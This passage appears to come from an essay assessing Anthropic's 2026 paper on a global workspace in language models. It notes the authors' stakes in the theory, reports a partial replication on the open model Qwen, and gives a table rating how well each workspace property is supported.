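Anthropic studied its own product and, according to its paper *A global workspace in language models* (2026), invited the commentators. Dehaene and Naccache also have a stake in the theory, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude to help draft their text. The commentaries contain real criticism, but they don't replace independent tests. Outsiders can't intervene on Claude's activations, though Anthropic has released code for applying the lens to open models.

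Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and report that they replicated the core claims, though the detailed results were mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on verbal report, control on request worked moderately well, and the layers divided less cleanly into bands. The experiments with several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures may reflect mistakes or a weaker model. For two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so the mundane explanation that Anthropic's team had ruled out for Claude remains possible for Qwen.

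The best-supported property in Claude is therefore only partly confirmed in other models. Smaller projects also make the method easier to check. *JLence* rebuilds the lens for four open models with roughly 1.5 to 9 billion weights, and *J-Space* works through a small example on another open model.

| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Built in | The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says |
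| Control on request | Weakly supported | Mentioning a concept works almost as well as asking the model to think about it |
| Silent reasoning | Supported in Claude | Swapping a step changes the conclusion, and removal prevents two-step answers; results on Qwen are mixed |
| Use by many operations | Supported for countries, weakly supported otherwise | 42 of 48 swaps worked for countries, 34 of 144 for the other subjects |
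| Some processing bypasses the J-space | Supported | The model uses line length without showing it in the lens |
| Automatic tasks are the ones that bypass it | Weakly supported | No independent rule says which tasks are automatic |
| Broadcast through the network's connections | Weakly supported | Disabling selected heads has a specific effect, but the strong amplification is partly built in |
| Limited capacity | Weakly supported | Few unrelated words fit, but two concepts don't interfere |
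| Ignition | Weakly supported | The switch is abrupt, but it also occurs outside the J-space |
| Separate specialised processors | Untested | The paper offers no evidence of them |
| Activity sustained by loops | Absent within a single pass | Transformers process each token in one direction |
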